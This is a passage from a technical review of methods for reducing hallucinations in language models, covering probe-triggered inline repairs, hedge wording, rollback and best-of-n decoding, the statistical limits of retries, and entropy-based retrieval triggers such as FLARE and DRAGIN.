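Monitoring an untrained model and inserting its repairs achieves more than half of the full reduction. Most of that comes from the inline effect, which Prasad and colleagues put at 24.9 points in their summary, slightly below the 26 in the table. The untrained model resolved only 21% of the errors the probes caught, so the inline effect can't depend mainly on correct repairs. More likely, a model becomes more careful after text in which it appears to doubt itself. Better repairs probably help too, since the effect grew to 35 points with training.

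The experiments don't include repairs inserted at random places. That comparison would show how much of the inline effect comes from the probes finding real errors and how much would come from any regular reminder to be careful.

The ten points from the trained model are surprising because the training rewarded only the repairs, not the main answers. Without inserted repairs, the model made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it didn't achieve this by saying less.

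Choosing the best of 32 repairs for each flag adds only one to two points. An answer gets about six flags, so this means writing around 200 repairs, or some 36,000 tokens.

### From 100 false claims to 13 points

With repairs inserted, the live system caught only 56% of false claims, although its classification probe had an AUC of 0.94 in offline tests. Most of the apparent drop may come from the strict threshold, at which the system wrongly flagged only about 1.8% of the claims that weren't false. If the scores of true and false spans followed two normal curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.94 would mean recall of about 54% at that false positive rate. The live system also had to find the spans itself and read hidden states that training had changed, so recall of 56% is respectable.

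Inserting repairs may make errors harder for the probes to detect. Recall on the untrained model was 62% with or without inserted repairs. On the trained model, it was 61% without them and 56% with them. The trained model's repairs may prevent the more obvious errors and leave the harder ones, or they may push the hidden states away from those the probes were trained on. The recall figures don't show which explanation is right.

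The probes catch 56 of every 100 false claims in the final system's text. Of those 56, the model corrects about 12, retracts 20 and mishandles 24. It therefore resolves 32, which seems inconsistent with a contribution of only 13 points.

The difference has two causes. First, the 100 claims are those that remain after training and the inline effect have already prevented many others. Second, the researchers count a true claim that the model wrongly changes as a new error. Per answer, the numbers work out as follows:

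| Step | False claims per answer |
|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 |
| After training | 15.8 |
| With repairs inserted | 9.6 |
| Minus claims corrected or retracted | −3.1 |
| Plus true claims wrongly changed | +0.9 |
| Final count | 7.4 |

The 3.1 resolved claims are 17.7% of the original 17.5, and the 0.9 damaged ones are 5.1%. The difference is 12.6 percentage points, which rounds to the 13.

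### What happens to true claims

In the main runs, the trained model changed every true claim that the probes had wrongly flagged, because training rewarded good corrections and retractions but never rewarded leaving a claim alone. The side context was meant to let the model overrule the probes, but after training the model no longer does so.

This may be less of a loss than it seems. The untrained model kept between 29% and 44% of the true claims that were wrongly flagged, but it also kept 39% of the false claims in the training data. Whether it kept a claim was therefore almost no guide to whether the claim was true. Obeso and colleagues found a similar weakness when they asked models whether a sentence in their own answer contained a hallucination. The AUC was 0.81–0.89 on short trivia answers but only 0.58–0.68 on long ones. For long answers, a probe seems to be more reliable than asking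 the model.

A false alarm can make the model correct something that wasn't wrong. In one of the paper's randomly chosen examples, an answer about contract law used an imaginary sculptor named Moreau, who refuses to finish a statue. The probe flagged this, and the model interrupted its answer to say that no such sculptor was known.

Repairing a real error can also damage true information and leave the reader worse informed than before, as happened with two answers. One gave invented details about *Eisner v. Macomber*, a real US Supreme Court case on taxation, and in retracting them the model wrote that the case didn't seem to exist. The other named the wrong conference for a well-known machine-learning algorithm, and the model then wrote that it didn't recognise the algorithm.

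Inserted repairs cut the number of claims per answer from 63.6 to 59.1. False claims fell by more than the total, so claims not judged false rose from about 46 to 49.5. By that count, the answers became more informative, but the gain is uncertain because the count includes some claims the grader couldn't verify and probably some statements from the repairs themselves.

Counting claims also misses the loss of detail. Most of the successful corrections among the 20 random examples deny a specific claim and offer a more general one. For example, the model withdrew an invented 2010 study on cancer metabolism and said, correctly but without citing any, that numerous studies had examined the question.

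The repairs may also be tiresome to read, since each answer has about six. When Gemini compared the trained model's answers with the original model's, it preferred the trained model's 50.9% of the time. But the answers it compared had no inserted repairs, so the result doesn't show whether people would accept such frequent interruptions.

### When repairs derail an answer

In about 3% of answers, inserted repairs badly disrupted the text. This typically began with a wrong repair near the start that contradicted the premise of the question. In one answer about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, another real Supreme Court case, the model first made a good correction about what the government had seized. Later it made a wrong retraction, writing that it had never heard of the case. For the rest of the answer, it alternated between discussing the case and writing that it didn't know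 it.

A repair changes what the model treats as established when it writes later text. This effect produces the 35-point gain, but it also means that a wrong repair can do more damage than the error it was meant to fix. The researchers expect a stronger model, trained on text that already contains repairs, to avoid the problem. Until then, a builder could forbid repairs that reject the subject of the user's question, or stop inserting repairs once two of them contradict each other.

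### Grading with the tool that trained the probes

Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the labels for all four probes and graded the final results with the same prompts. Random mistakes in its grading would affect the original and trained models about equally, but consistent mistakes are more worrying. If Gemini tends to accept a certain kind of vague correction, the reward probe learns to accept it, the model learns to write it, and Gemini counts it as a success in the final test.

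The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand, using their own web searches, but they don't report how often they agreed with Gemini. They count a claim as a hallucination only if Gemini judged it unsupported. This excludes claims with too little evidence either way, which made up about 12% of claims in the training data. Obeso and colleagues treated such claims as false. Excluding them means a model could lower its hallucination count by making claims that are harder to check. A separate grader, or a few hundred answers checked by people who hadn't seen Gemini's verdicts, would make the 58% much more convincing.

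### Choosing words for a hedge

Hedging a true claim does little harm, but the wording of a hedge has to match the risk.

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, matched phrases to levels of confidence using research on how people interpret them. A probe score measures the risk that a claim is false, so the matching confidence is 1 minus the score. If the scores are calibrated, the phrases translate like this:

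| Probe score | Wording |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | certain |
| 0.10–0.20 | very likely |
| 0.20–0.30 | quite likely |
| 0.30–0.45 | likely |
| 0.45–0.60 | possible |
| 0.60–0.70 | somewhat doubtful |
| 0.70–0.80 | unlikely |
| 0.80–0.90 | almost impossible |
| Above 0.90 | impossible |

The probe gave Varga's birth year, 1902, a hallucination score of 0.83. "Probably 1902" would be far too confident, and it would be odd to write that Varga was very unlikely to have been born in 1902 and leave it there. Hedging a claim as written therefore makes sense only up to a score of about 0.6. Above that, it's better to retract the claim, look it up or make it less specific.

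"Probably in the early 1900s" can be fair even when "probably in 1902" isn't, because the broader claim is true whenever the narrower one is. The scoring instructions in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) therefore require a more general version of a claim to get a higher confidence than the specific one. A system could widen the date range until "probably" is accurate, though it would need a new score for each version.

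Whether a hedge is in the first person also matters. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes an experiment with 404 people in which "I'm not sure, but..." made participants less likely to agree with the system and more accurate in their own answers. "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant. A model can also express doubt as a number. *LoVeC* (2025) trains models to write a confidence score alongside each statement in a long answer, which software can read more easily than a phrase.

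Eikema and colleagues used their hedging phrases to train three models to hedge. They drew ten answers to each training question, measured how often the other nine contradicted each answer, and added the phrase for that level of agreement to the answer. They then scored how well the trained models' hedges matched how consistent their answers were, where 0.5 means no relation and 1 is a perfect match. The original models scored 0.52–0.53, and asking them to express uncertainty raised this only to 0.55–0.59. Training raised it to 0.71–0.79 with the hedge woven into the sentence, and to 0.59–0.73 with the hedge added at the end. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points in tests of one of the models.

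These hedges reflect how consistent a model's answers are, not whether they are correct. If a model wrongly gave 1902 every time, its answer would be marked as certain. A probe trained on checked facts could in principle catch that error, so it may be a better source of hedges than agreement between samples.

### Hedges driven by internal signals

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, changed how much doubt a model expresses by editing its hidden states. They averaged the hidden states for questions that the model answered hesitantly, and subtracted the average for questions that it answered confidently. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction r. While the model writes, the system changes each hidden state h to

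h + αr

A positive α makes the model sound less sure, and a negative one makes it sound more sure. The aim is to match the doubt the model expresses to its semantic entropy, which measures how widely several sampled answers differ in meaning. Sampling is slow, so the researchers also trained a probe to predict this entropy from the question alone. When they used the prediction to detect errors on TriviaQA, AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.74.

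Across three sets of short questions, the method reduced the share that Llama-3.1-8B answered with a confident error from 32.4% to 22.3%, while correct answers fell only from 48.5% to 46.4%. Most of the improvement came from the model refusing to answer rather than hedging. Refusals rose by 8.8 points, while hedged errors rose by 3.4 points. Total errors, hedged or not, fell by 6.7 points.

The method added doubt mostly to incorrect answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, expressed doubt rose from 0.49 to 0.61 for incorrect answers and from 0.17 to 0.20 for correct ones. However, all the answers were short, and the method sets one level of doubt for the whole answer. In a biography, the model may need to express doubt about the birth year but not about the birthplace next to it.

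Obeso and colleagues found a few examples in which their adapters made a model more cautious, though no one had asked it to hedge. When asked for a referee's name, the adapted 70B Llama model still gave a wrong one but added that it couldn't confirm it. In a treatment plan for a woman with mania after childbirth, it left out the drug doses that the original model had given, including a lithium dose too low for her condition.

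The caution can come late, though. When asked about collagen for knee arthritis, the adapted 8B model cited studies by year and journal as evidence, but it wrote that it couldn't find them only in the reference list at the end.

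## Resampling or rescoring a span the probe flags

Resampling replaces a wrong year, while an inserted correction leaves it in the text. Resampling works only if the model produces the right year at least some of the time.

### Rolling back and writing the span again

When the probe flags "1902" as Varga's birth year, rollback works like this:

1. Find the first token of the flagged span, here "19".
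2. Delete that token and everything after it.
3. Have the model write a new continuation from that point.
4. Score the new span. Keep it if the score is below the threshold, and otherwise return to step 2, up to a fixed number of tries.

Deleting a flagged span takes little computation because serving software stores its intermediate results for each token and can discard those after any earlier point. But a model that always picks the most probable token would write "1902" again unless something changes before it continues. *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (2026) applies rollback to models that describe images, and bans the flagged word and its synonyms. *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?* (2026) applies rollback to program code and lowers the scores of continuations that have already failed. It also caps total tokens at twice the maximum answer length, so the system can't retry one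 hard passage forever.

*DSVD* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version for factual text called Dynamic Self-Verify Decoding. Its trained probe consists of a small network at each layer of the model. To get training labels, the researchers had the model answer short questions and compared its answers with the correct ones. In each wrong answer, they marked the error at the position where the model would have been most likely to continue with the right answer. This method doesn't need a human or a second model to find the errors.

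The system watches the last ten tokens. If any of them scores above 0.5, it goes back ten tokens and writes five candidate continuations of 20 tokens each. It uses beam search, which extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most probable. It then picks the candidate with the highest value of

Σ (log p − 0.1 × log z)

where p is the model's probability for each token and z is its probe score. A token with a probe score of 0.05 adds 0.30 to the total, and one with a score of 0.8 adds only 0.02. This gives the safer token the same advantage as multiplying its probability by about 1.3, so the model's own preferences still count for most of the choice.

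The researchers go back ten tokens because their probe tends to flag an error slightly after it occurs. But going back a fixed distance can delete correct words before the error or leave the beginning of a long name in place. Their published algorithm also never checks the chosen candidate against the threshold. This prevents endless retries, but the system can keep a continuation that the probe would still flag.

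The gains on long answers were small. FActScore, which measures the factual precision of generated biographies, rose from 32.6 to 33.3 for Llama-2-7B, from 35.9 to 37.7 for Llama-3-8B and from 25.6 to 28.1 for Qwen2.5-7B. Choosing between candidates without the probe scores still gave more than half of each gain, so most of the benefit seems to come from rewriting in the right places. Rolling back wherever the model's top two tokens had similar probabilities did worse than the probe-based method on all three models, and worse than no rollback on two of them.

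Monitoring alone added about 5% to the time per token, and with ten rollbacks in an answer the total increase was about 20%. These delays understate the extra computation because the system generates the five candidates in parallel. For each rollback, it generates 100 candidate tokens and keeps 20.

### Keeping the lowest-scoring continuation

Best-of-n selection can run without a flag. The system draws n continuations from the same point, scores each one, keeps the one with the lowest risk, and repeats from there.

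*Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) is an early example that aims to stop models from contradicting or adding to a document they have been given. Its trained classifier reads attention weights instead of hidden states, comparing how much each part of the model attends to the document and to the text the model has just written. The system draws eight candidates for each span of eight tokens and keeps the one the classifier rates most faithful. This raised the share of correct news summaries from 49.0% to 58.6%.

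Classifiers that read hidden states scored only 47.5–48.9% in the same test, slightly worse than ordinary generation. Yet in Chuang and colleagues' detection tests on eight-token chunks, these classifiers had AUCs of 0.95–0.97 on the kind of task they were trained on, compared with 0.85–0.87 for the attention classifier. On a different task, their AUCs fell to 0.56–0.59, compared with 0.66 for the attention classifier. A builder should therefore test how well a probe selects between candidates on new text before relying on its AUC as a detector.

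Zhu, Rong and Luo (2026), in *Token-Guard*, use no trained probe at all. They score each candidate token by

0.6 × similarity + 0.4 × probability

where similarity is the cosine between the token's hidden state and the average hidden state of the text so far. Here a higher score is better, and the system rejects tokens below 0.4. It groups the accepted tokens into segments and scores each segment on its tokens' scores, the smoothness of its hidden states and its similarity to the prompt. It accepts segments above 0.75 and discards those below 0.55. For those in between, it rewrites the weakest token and its two neighbours, up to three times. Finally it assembles segments into an answer, and returns "cannot answer" if the result still scores too low after two rounds.

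Similarity to earlier text is a weak sign of truth, since 1902 and 1911 fit a sentence about Varga's birth equally well. A token with a similarity above 0.67 also passes the first check, however improbable it is. But most of the tests supplied a passage containing the answer, which makes staying close to the prompt more useful.

In these tests, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, rose from 28.3 to 51.0 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 44.3 to 54.0 for Qwen3-8B. Part of this gain came from instructions written for each dataset. On two datasets, removing them lowered the average F1 from 56.2 to 43.9. The method took an average of 113 seconds and about 12,100 tokens per answer, compared with 10 seconds and 780 tokens when the model only reasoned step by step.

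### Penalising risky tokens before choosing one

Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, avoid the usual one-token delay with a system called DESCAPE. Its probe takes the current hidden state and the vector for a candidate token as input, so it can score candidates such as "02" and "11" before the model writes either.

The probe is trained, but not on examples of errors. The researchers switched off the feed-forward networks in one block of layers at a time and found the block that mattered most for producing correct answers. In Llama-3.1-8B this was layers 12 to 18. For each candidate token, they then measured

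δ = log p(token) − log p(token with that block switched off)

This value was high for names and numbers and near zero for words such as "the". False tokens had unusually high values more often than true ones did. Measuring δ directly means running the model twice at each step, so the researchers trained the probe to predict it. At each token, the system then does the following:

1. Take 12 candidate tokens for each of five partial texts.
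2. Predict δ for each candidate.
3. Start from the log of the candidate's probability. If δ is above 3, subtract 0.5 × (δ − 3). If δ is between 0.5 and 3, add 0.3.
4. Keep the five partial texts with the best running totals.

Suppose the model gives "02" a probability of 0.40 with δ = 5, and "11" a probability of 0.25 with δ = 2. The first scores ln 0.40 − 1.0 = −1.92 and the second ln 0.25 + 0.3 = −1.09, so "11" moves ahead. With these values of δ, "11" moves ahead only if "02" is less than about 3.7 times as probable. If the model gave "02" a probability of 0.90 and "11" only 0.08, "02" would stay ahead.

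The results are mixed:

| Model | FActScore: most probable token | FActScore: beam search | FActScore: DESCAPE | Natural Questions: most probable token | Natural Questions: beam search | Natural Questions: DESCAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.1 | 44.9 | 67.2 | 10.1 | 7.7 | 1.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 47.0 | 48.2 | 47.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.7 | 41.4 | 40.8 | 11.1 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

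The Natural Questions columns show the percentage of answers that match the reference exactly. DESCAPE raised FActScore by 20 points on Llama but by very little on the other two models, where plain beam search scored slightly higher.

The probe may contribute little even to the Llama gain. In a separate test on 100 prompts, the same decoder scored 57.8 with the penalty and bonus turned off and 61.6 with both on. This suggests that the signal adds closer to 4 points than 20, though those prompts may not be typical.

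The fall from 10.1 to 1.8 on Natural Questions probably makes DESCAPE look less accurate than it is, because it tends to write longer answers and an exact match fails if the right name comes inside a sentence. F1, which gives credit for partial overlap, fell only from 25.2 to 23.4. Telling the model to answer with just a name or short phrase raised exact match by 13 points, though ordinary decoding might gain from that instruction too.

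DESCAPE took 1.10 times as long per token as picking the most probable token, compared with 1.54 times for ordinary beam search. In the 100-prompt test, the time per token roughly doubled when DESCAPE did not stop its search early.

The four systems use quite different signals:

| System | What it reads | Training | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Self-Verify Decoding | Hidden states at every layer | Probe trained on right and wrong answers | After a high score |
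| Lookback Lens | Attention weights | Classifier trained on marked errors | After every eight tokens |
| Token-Guard | Hidden-state similarity and token probability | None | At each token and segment |
| DESCAPE | Hidden state and candidate token | Probe trained to predict δ, without error labels | Before choosing each token |

### How far retries can go

Suppose a trigger has 70% recall and a 10% false positive rate, and 20% of the model's draws for a span are false. Of 100 draws, the trigger accepts 72 of the 80 true ones and 6 of the 20 false ones, so 6/78, or 7.7%, of accepted draws are false.

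If the draws are independent, retrying doesn't change this percentage. The general rule is

odds of error after acceptance = odds before × (1 − recall)/(1 − false positive rate)

With these numbers, the check cuts the odds that an accepted span is wrong to a third, whether the system accepts the first draw or the fifth. Retries give the system more spans it can accept, but they don't make the accepted ones more reliable. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same kind of limit for programs checked by imperfect tests. Some weak models couldn't match a single attempt by a stronger model, regardless of the number of retries.

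Suppose the model doesn't know Varga's birth year and every draw is false. The chance that the trigger catches five in a row is 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17, so a false year has an 83% chance of getting through within five draws.

That calculation assumes that the trigger's misses are independent. If the model writes "1902" every time, the probe gives it the same score, and the chance of a wrong year getting past the probe stays at 30%. Banning the flagged year forces the model to try others. This helps if the model then writes the correct year, but otherwise it raises the risk towards 83%.

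A real system meets both kinds of span without knowing which is which. Suppose the model always gets 80 of 100 spans right and always gets the other 20 wrong, and the trigger's mistakes are independent. The starting error rate is still 20%, but each retry now does less good than the one before:

| Draw | True spans accepted | False spans accepted | Share of these that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
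| First | 72.0 | 6.0 | 7.7% |
| Second | 7.2 | 4.2 | 37% |
| Third | 0.7 | 2.9 | 80% |
| Fourth | 0.1 | 2.1 | 97% |
| Fifth | 0.01 | 1.4 | 99.5% |

After five draws, 17% of the accepted spans are false, only slightly below the original 20%. The first retry is worthwhile if the harm from a false span is less than about 1.7 times the benefit of a true one. Each draw from the third on adds more false spans than true ones, because when a span keeps getting flagged, the model probably hasn't learned the fact.

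Stroebl and colleagues found that problems that needed many attempts were harder, and that a solution that finally passed was more likely to be wrong. The best number of attempts was often below ten, and could be zero when a wrong program did more harm than a right one did good.

### What more samples add

Best-of-n selection also stops improving fairly soon on factual questions. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, drew 32 answers to each question and kept the one their linear probe rated most likely to be correct. These are the percentages of questions Qwen3-14B got right:

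| Questions | Average single answer | Most common of 32 | Chosen by probe | At least one of 32 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9 | 77.1 | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7 | 30.6 | 31.5 | 44.7 |
| Natural Questions | 44.0 | 49.2 | 45.8 | 69.5 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 6.6 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 24.6 |

Using the probe to choose an answer worked about as well as taking the most common answer. On TriviaQA, doubling the number of samples from 16 to 32 left the probe's accuracy at 77.8%, although the share of questions with at least one correct answer among the samples rose from 86.0% to 87.9%.

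For resampling, the AUC to measure is the one among answers to the same question. The probe's was only 0.65, compared with an average of about 0.85 across all answers to all questions. It could detect that the model was unlikely to get Varga's birth year right, but it was much worse at choosing between 1902 and 1911.

Probes trained on right and wrong answers can improve accuracy somewhat by choosing among resampled answers. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) trained probes mostly on questions the model could answer, then drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 hard questions. Averaged over three models, choosing the answer the probe scored highest gave 23.7% accuracy, compared with 22.0% for the most common answer and 21.2% for a single answer generated by taking the most probable token at each step. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong, so no method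 of choosing among them could have succeeded.

On 9% of questions, the model never wrote the correct answer, but the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one when the researchers added it by hand. A model can therefore encode a fact that it will almost never state, even with resampling.

Selection can work better when a checker can examine more than a name or date. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, GPT-4o-mini retried mathematics problems it had first answered incorrectly, and a separate detector chose among ten solutions to each. The detector chose a correct solution 31.8% of the time, compared with 25.8% for majority voting; the highest possible score was 56.4%. When Prasad and colleagues used their reward probes to choose among an untrained model's repairs, the results kept improving up to 256 samples.

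Resampling only the flagged spans takes far less computation than sampling many whole answers. Choosing the best of 32 answers of 700 tokens each means generating 22,400 tokens, and the reader can't see anything until the system has chosen. If an answer has 13 flagged spans and the system samples five replacements of five tokens for each, that adds 325 tokens.

### Selecting for the probe's blind spots

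Any false span that survives resampling is one the probe scored too low, and choosing the sample with the lowest score selects for such spans more strongly. Suppose 5% of a model's false years score below 0.1. If the model doesn't know the year and the system draws 32 different guesses, there is an 81% chance that at least one scores below 0.1. The system will then choose one of these guesses and could present it very confidently.

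The winning sample's score therefore can't serve as its probability of error, even if the probe was well calibrated on ordinary text. To get a usable probability, an operator has to recalibrate the probe on outputs that were chosen from the same number of samples. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) recommends measuring a checker's error rates again whenever the model that writes the text changes, because wrong outputs from stronger models pass fixed checks more often. It also warns that adding AI judges can make a system more likely to accept wrong answers if the judges tend to miss the same errors.

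Comparing the redraws provides another check without extra sampling. If four draws give 1911, 1911, 1902 and 1911, the model has probably learned the year and "1902" was a bad sample, which resampling can fix. If they give 1902, 1911, 1908 and 1895, the model probably hasn't learned the year, and the lowest-scoring year is likely to be wrong too. The system should then stop drawing and retract the year, make it less specific or look it up.

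## Retrieving when token probabilities are low

Looking up Elsa Varga's birth year requires a rule for when to search. The simplest rule uses only the model's own token probabilities, so a probe is worth building for retrieval only if it works better than this rule.

### FLARE: checking a draft sentence

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, introduced FLARE, which checks each sentence before adding it to the answer:

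1. Search with the user's question, and write the first sentence using the documents found.
2. Draft the next sentence without any documents.
3. If every token in the draft has a probability of at least θ, keep it.
4. Otherwise, turn the draft into a search query, put the documents found in front of the question, and write the sentence again.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the answer ends.

With θ = 0 the system never searches after the first sentence, and with θ = 1 it searches for every sentence. Because a single token with probability below θ triggers a search, longer sentences trigger searches more often, just as longer spans raise more false alarms under span-max.

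The draft makes a good query because it shows what the model is about to write. Jiang and colleagues tested this on 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require linking two facts, such as why the founder of a fashion brand died. When the system ran a search for every sentence, using the draft as the query gave 48.8% exactly correct answers, compared with 39.0% when using the previous sentence.

But an error in the draft can mislead the search. If the model drafts "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania", the search may return pages about Pennsylvania, although Biden attended the University of Delaware. To avoid this, FLARE can mask (leave out) every token with a probability below a second threshold, β. It can also have another model write a question for each doubtful phrase, such as "Which university did Joe Biden attend?" The two methods worked about equally well on longer answers.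 On 2WikiMultihopQA, masking with β = 0.4 raised accuracy from 48.8% to 51.0%.

For comparison, the same GPT-3.5 model scored 39.4% with a single search at the start and 28.2% with no search. FLARE's gain over a single search was much smaller on ambiguous questions that need long answers (41.3% against 40.0%), and it gave no significant gain on a set of open-ended "explain this" questions.

### DRAGIN: weighting entropy by attention

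Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DRAGIN*, give each token a score:

score = entropy × highest attention from any later token × s

Attention is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the model gives to an earlier token when it processes a later one. DRAGIN takes this weight from the last layer. The idea is that an uncertain token matters more if later text depends on it. The factor s is 0 for stop words such as "the" and "of", and 1 for everything else.

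Because the score depends on later tokens, the model has to write past a token before the system can score it. When a score exceeds the threshold θ, the system deletes that token and everything after it, searches for documents, and continues from that point with the retrieved documents in the prompt.

The system also uses attention to build the query. It takes the 25 or 35 earlier tokens, from both the question and the answer, that the flagged token attended to most, and keeps them in their original order.

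Su and colleagues tested the query and the timing separately. On HotpotQA, another set of questions that link several facts, they kept DRAGIN's timing and changed only the query. The attention query gave 31.4% exact answers, compared with 26.2% for FLARE's masked sentence and 25.2% for the whole text. On a reading-comprehension dataset, they used the last complete sentence as the query and changed only the timing. DRAGIN's timing gave 18.7%, compared with 17.1% for searching after every sentence and 12.8% for FLARE's timing. A fair test of a probe as a trigger should therefore use the same query for every method.

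### One sentence through both

Suppose a model writes the sentence about Varga with these values, using natural logarithms for entropy:

| Token | Probability | Entropy | Highest later attention | DRAGIN score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| born | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| in | 0.90 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0 (stop word) |
| Szeged | 0.45 | 1.8 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 02 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

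With θ = 0.8, FLARE searches because the probabilities of "born", "Szeged" and "02" are all below the threshold. It would have searched even if the probability of "02" had been 1. With β = 0.4, it masks only "02", so the query ends "was born in Szeged in 19".

With θ = 0.6, DRAGIN flags only "02". It deletes those digits and searches with the words they attended to, perhaps "Elsa Varga engineer born". Either query should find a biography of Varga if the collection has one. FLARE then rewrites the whole sentence, while DRAGIN keeps everything before "02", including the "19". This works because Varga was born in 1911, but if the year had been 1897, the model would have to continue from a wrong "19".

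Su and colleagues give a real example in which the two methods get different results. The question was how many people could sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played. The model named the right arena, the Androscoggin Bank Colisée, but gave the wrong capacity, 4,250. DRAGIN flagged the number and searched for "seat Androscoggin Bank Colisée seating capacity", which found the correct figure, 3,677.

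The first sentence was already correct, but FLARE triggered a search on it because parts of the names had low probabilities. FLARE then masked "Lewiston", "Androscoggin" and "Bank" out of the query. The search returned an irrelevant passage, and the final answer was wrong. The researchers chose this example to show their own method's advantage over FLARE, but the problem is likely to be common. A rare name often gets a low probability even when it is right, and it may be the most useful word in the query.

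### Uncertain wording and confident errors

FLARE can search even when the model knows the fact, because a low probability may only reflect a choice between equally good words. DRAGIN filters out stop words, but this doesn't help when the choice is between content words such as "engineer" and "designer".

Technical vocabulary can have a similar effect. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that FLARE used 517 tokens per biomedical question, compared with 40 without retrieval, and attributes this to FLARE's sensitivity to medical terms. The searches still raised accuracy from 55.2% to 63.4%.

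The opposite failure is missing an error that the model writes with high confidence. In one of Min and colleagues' examples, DRAGIN assigned low uncertainty to the name of the wrong film director and high uncertainty to "II", which came straight from the question. Lowering the threshold enough to catch the wrong name would also trigger searches on many harmless tokens.

How often this happens depends on whether low probability indicates missing knowledge. Jiang and colleagues based FLARE on evidence that large models tend to be well calibrated, but Min and colleagues argue that they often aren't. In Min and colleagues' tests, FLARE and DRAGIN did little better than no retrieval on questions about very rare names. Both methods ran searches, so a failure to trigger can't be the only problem. The searches may have come at the wrong moment or used the wrong query.

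While the model writes, one system checks whether the two names in a claim ever appear close together in a large training corpus, and searches if they don't. It doesn't use the model's confidence. With GPT-4.1 on 2WikiMultihopQA, this scored 64.6%, compared with 60.0% for one search at the start, 54.7% for no search and 49.8% for FLARE. It can still miss errors, because two names may appear together without the claimed relation between them.

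A single search at the start is a surprisingly strong baseline. It beat both FLARE and DRAGIN in all six comparisons when Min and colleagues tested three sizes of the open model OLMo-2 on two datasets. However, other researchers' tests of FLARE may underrate it. In some of Su and colleagues' tests, FLARE averaged less than one search per question, so their version seems to have left out the original method's opening search.

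Results also vary greatly between set-ups. In *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang and Pei, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B answered 32.8% of HotpotQA questions correctly without retrieval, 65.9% with FLARE and 67.3% with DRAGIN. Those tests used a search engine that compares meanings, whereas the OLMo-2 tests mainly used keyword search. A trigger's poor score may therefore be partly due to the search engine.

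Even a good search can fail to help. In one case Su and colleagues describe, DRAGIN found the right passage about the University of Kansas along with two irrelevant ones, but a small Llama model still answered wrongly.

### Searching when entropy changes suddenly

A trigger can also start a search too late. *Modeling Uncertainty Trends for Timely Retrieval in Dynamic RAG* reports that, in 100 manually checked samples, 33% of DRAGIN's searches came after the model had written something wrong. DRAGIN deletes the token it flags but keeps any earlier error, such as the "19" in the example of a birth in 1897.

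The paper's alternative, Entropy-Trend Constraint (ETC), looks for sudden changes in entropy. It leaves out stop words and computes the second difference of the remaining entropies:

D = H(t) − 2H(t − 1) + H(t − 2)

Here H(t) is the entropy at the latest token. If three tokens in a row have entropies of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.5, D is 1.5 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.1. If entropy rises steadily from 1.0 to 1.5 to 2.0, D is 0, even though the model ends up less certain than in the first case. ETC searches when the size of D, after smoothing, reaches a threshold α, so a sharp fall in entropy can also trigger a search.

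Smoothing averages each value of D with the one before it and gives less weight to whichever is further from the average so far. An isolated spike in entropy makes D jump up and then down, and these two values largely cancel when averaged. This prevents some unnecessary searches, but it could also hide the brief jump in entropy that Chakrabarti found at the start of a fabrication. But in the manual check, smoothing didn't make late searches more frequent.

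ETC reduced the share of late searches from 33% to 22%, and it searched 8.6 tokens earlier than DRAGIN on average. It also searched less often, 1.3 times per question compared with 3.3. Since ETC builds its queries the same way as DRAGIN, the improvement should come mainly from better timing.

On four question-answering datasets, ETC averaged 0.344 with Llama 2 7B, compared with 0.307 for DRAGIN, and 0.376 with Vicuna-13B, compared with 0.355. With Llama 3 8B, the best alternative to ETC was searching once at the start, which averaged 0.375. The paper reports an average of 0.420 for ETC on that model, but the individual scores it lists for ETC average 0.407. The advantage may not carry over to other models, since searching once at the start beat ETC in four of the six OLMo-2 comparisons.

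Many searches did not improve the answer. The paper calls a search redundant if the model could have answered correctly without it, and reports that 95% of DRAGIN's searches and 79% of ETC's were redundant. These shares are hard to reconcile with the main results, in which the models gave exactly the right answer to fewer than 20% of the same kind of question without retrieval. The count probably includes searches that failed to correct a wrong answer.

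In 54 cases, DRAGIN searched at the first token. Only 10 of those answers improved, and the other 44 were the same or worse than without retrieval. This may be because an answer can begin in many ways, so high entropy at the first token is weak evidence that the model lacks a fact.

### Deciding from the first few tokens

*L-RAG* (Voloshyn, 2026) averages entropy over the first tokens of a response to decide whether to retrieve more text. In a short response, these tokens may contain the answer itself. The model begins answering from a short summary of a document. If the average entropy is above a threshold τ, the system retrieves detailed passages and the model starts again.

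Voloshyn tested this on 500 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, using Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft:

| Method | Questions with a search | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No document | 0% | 53.8% |
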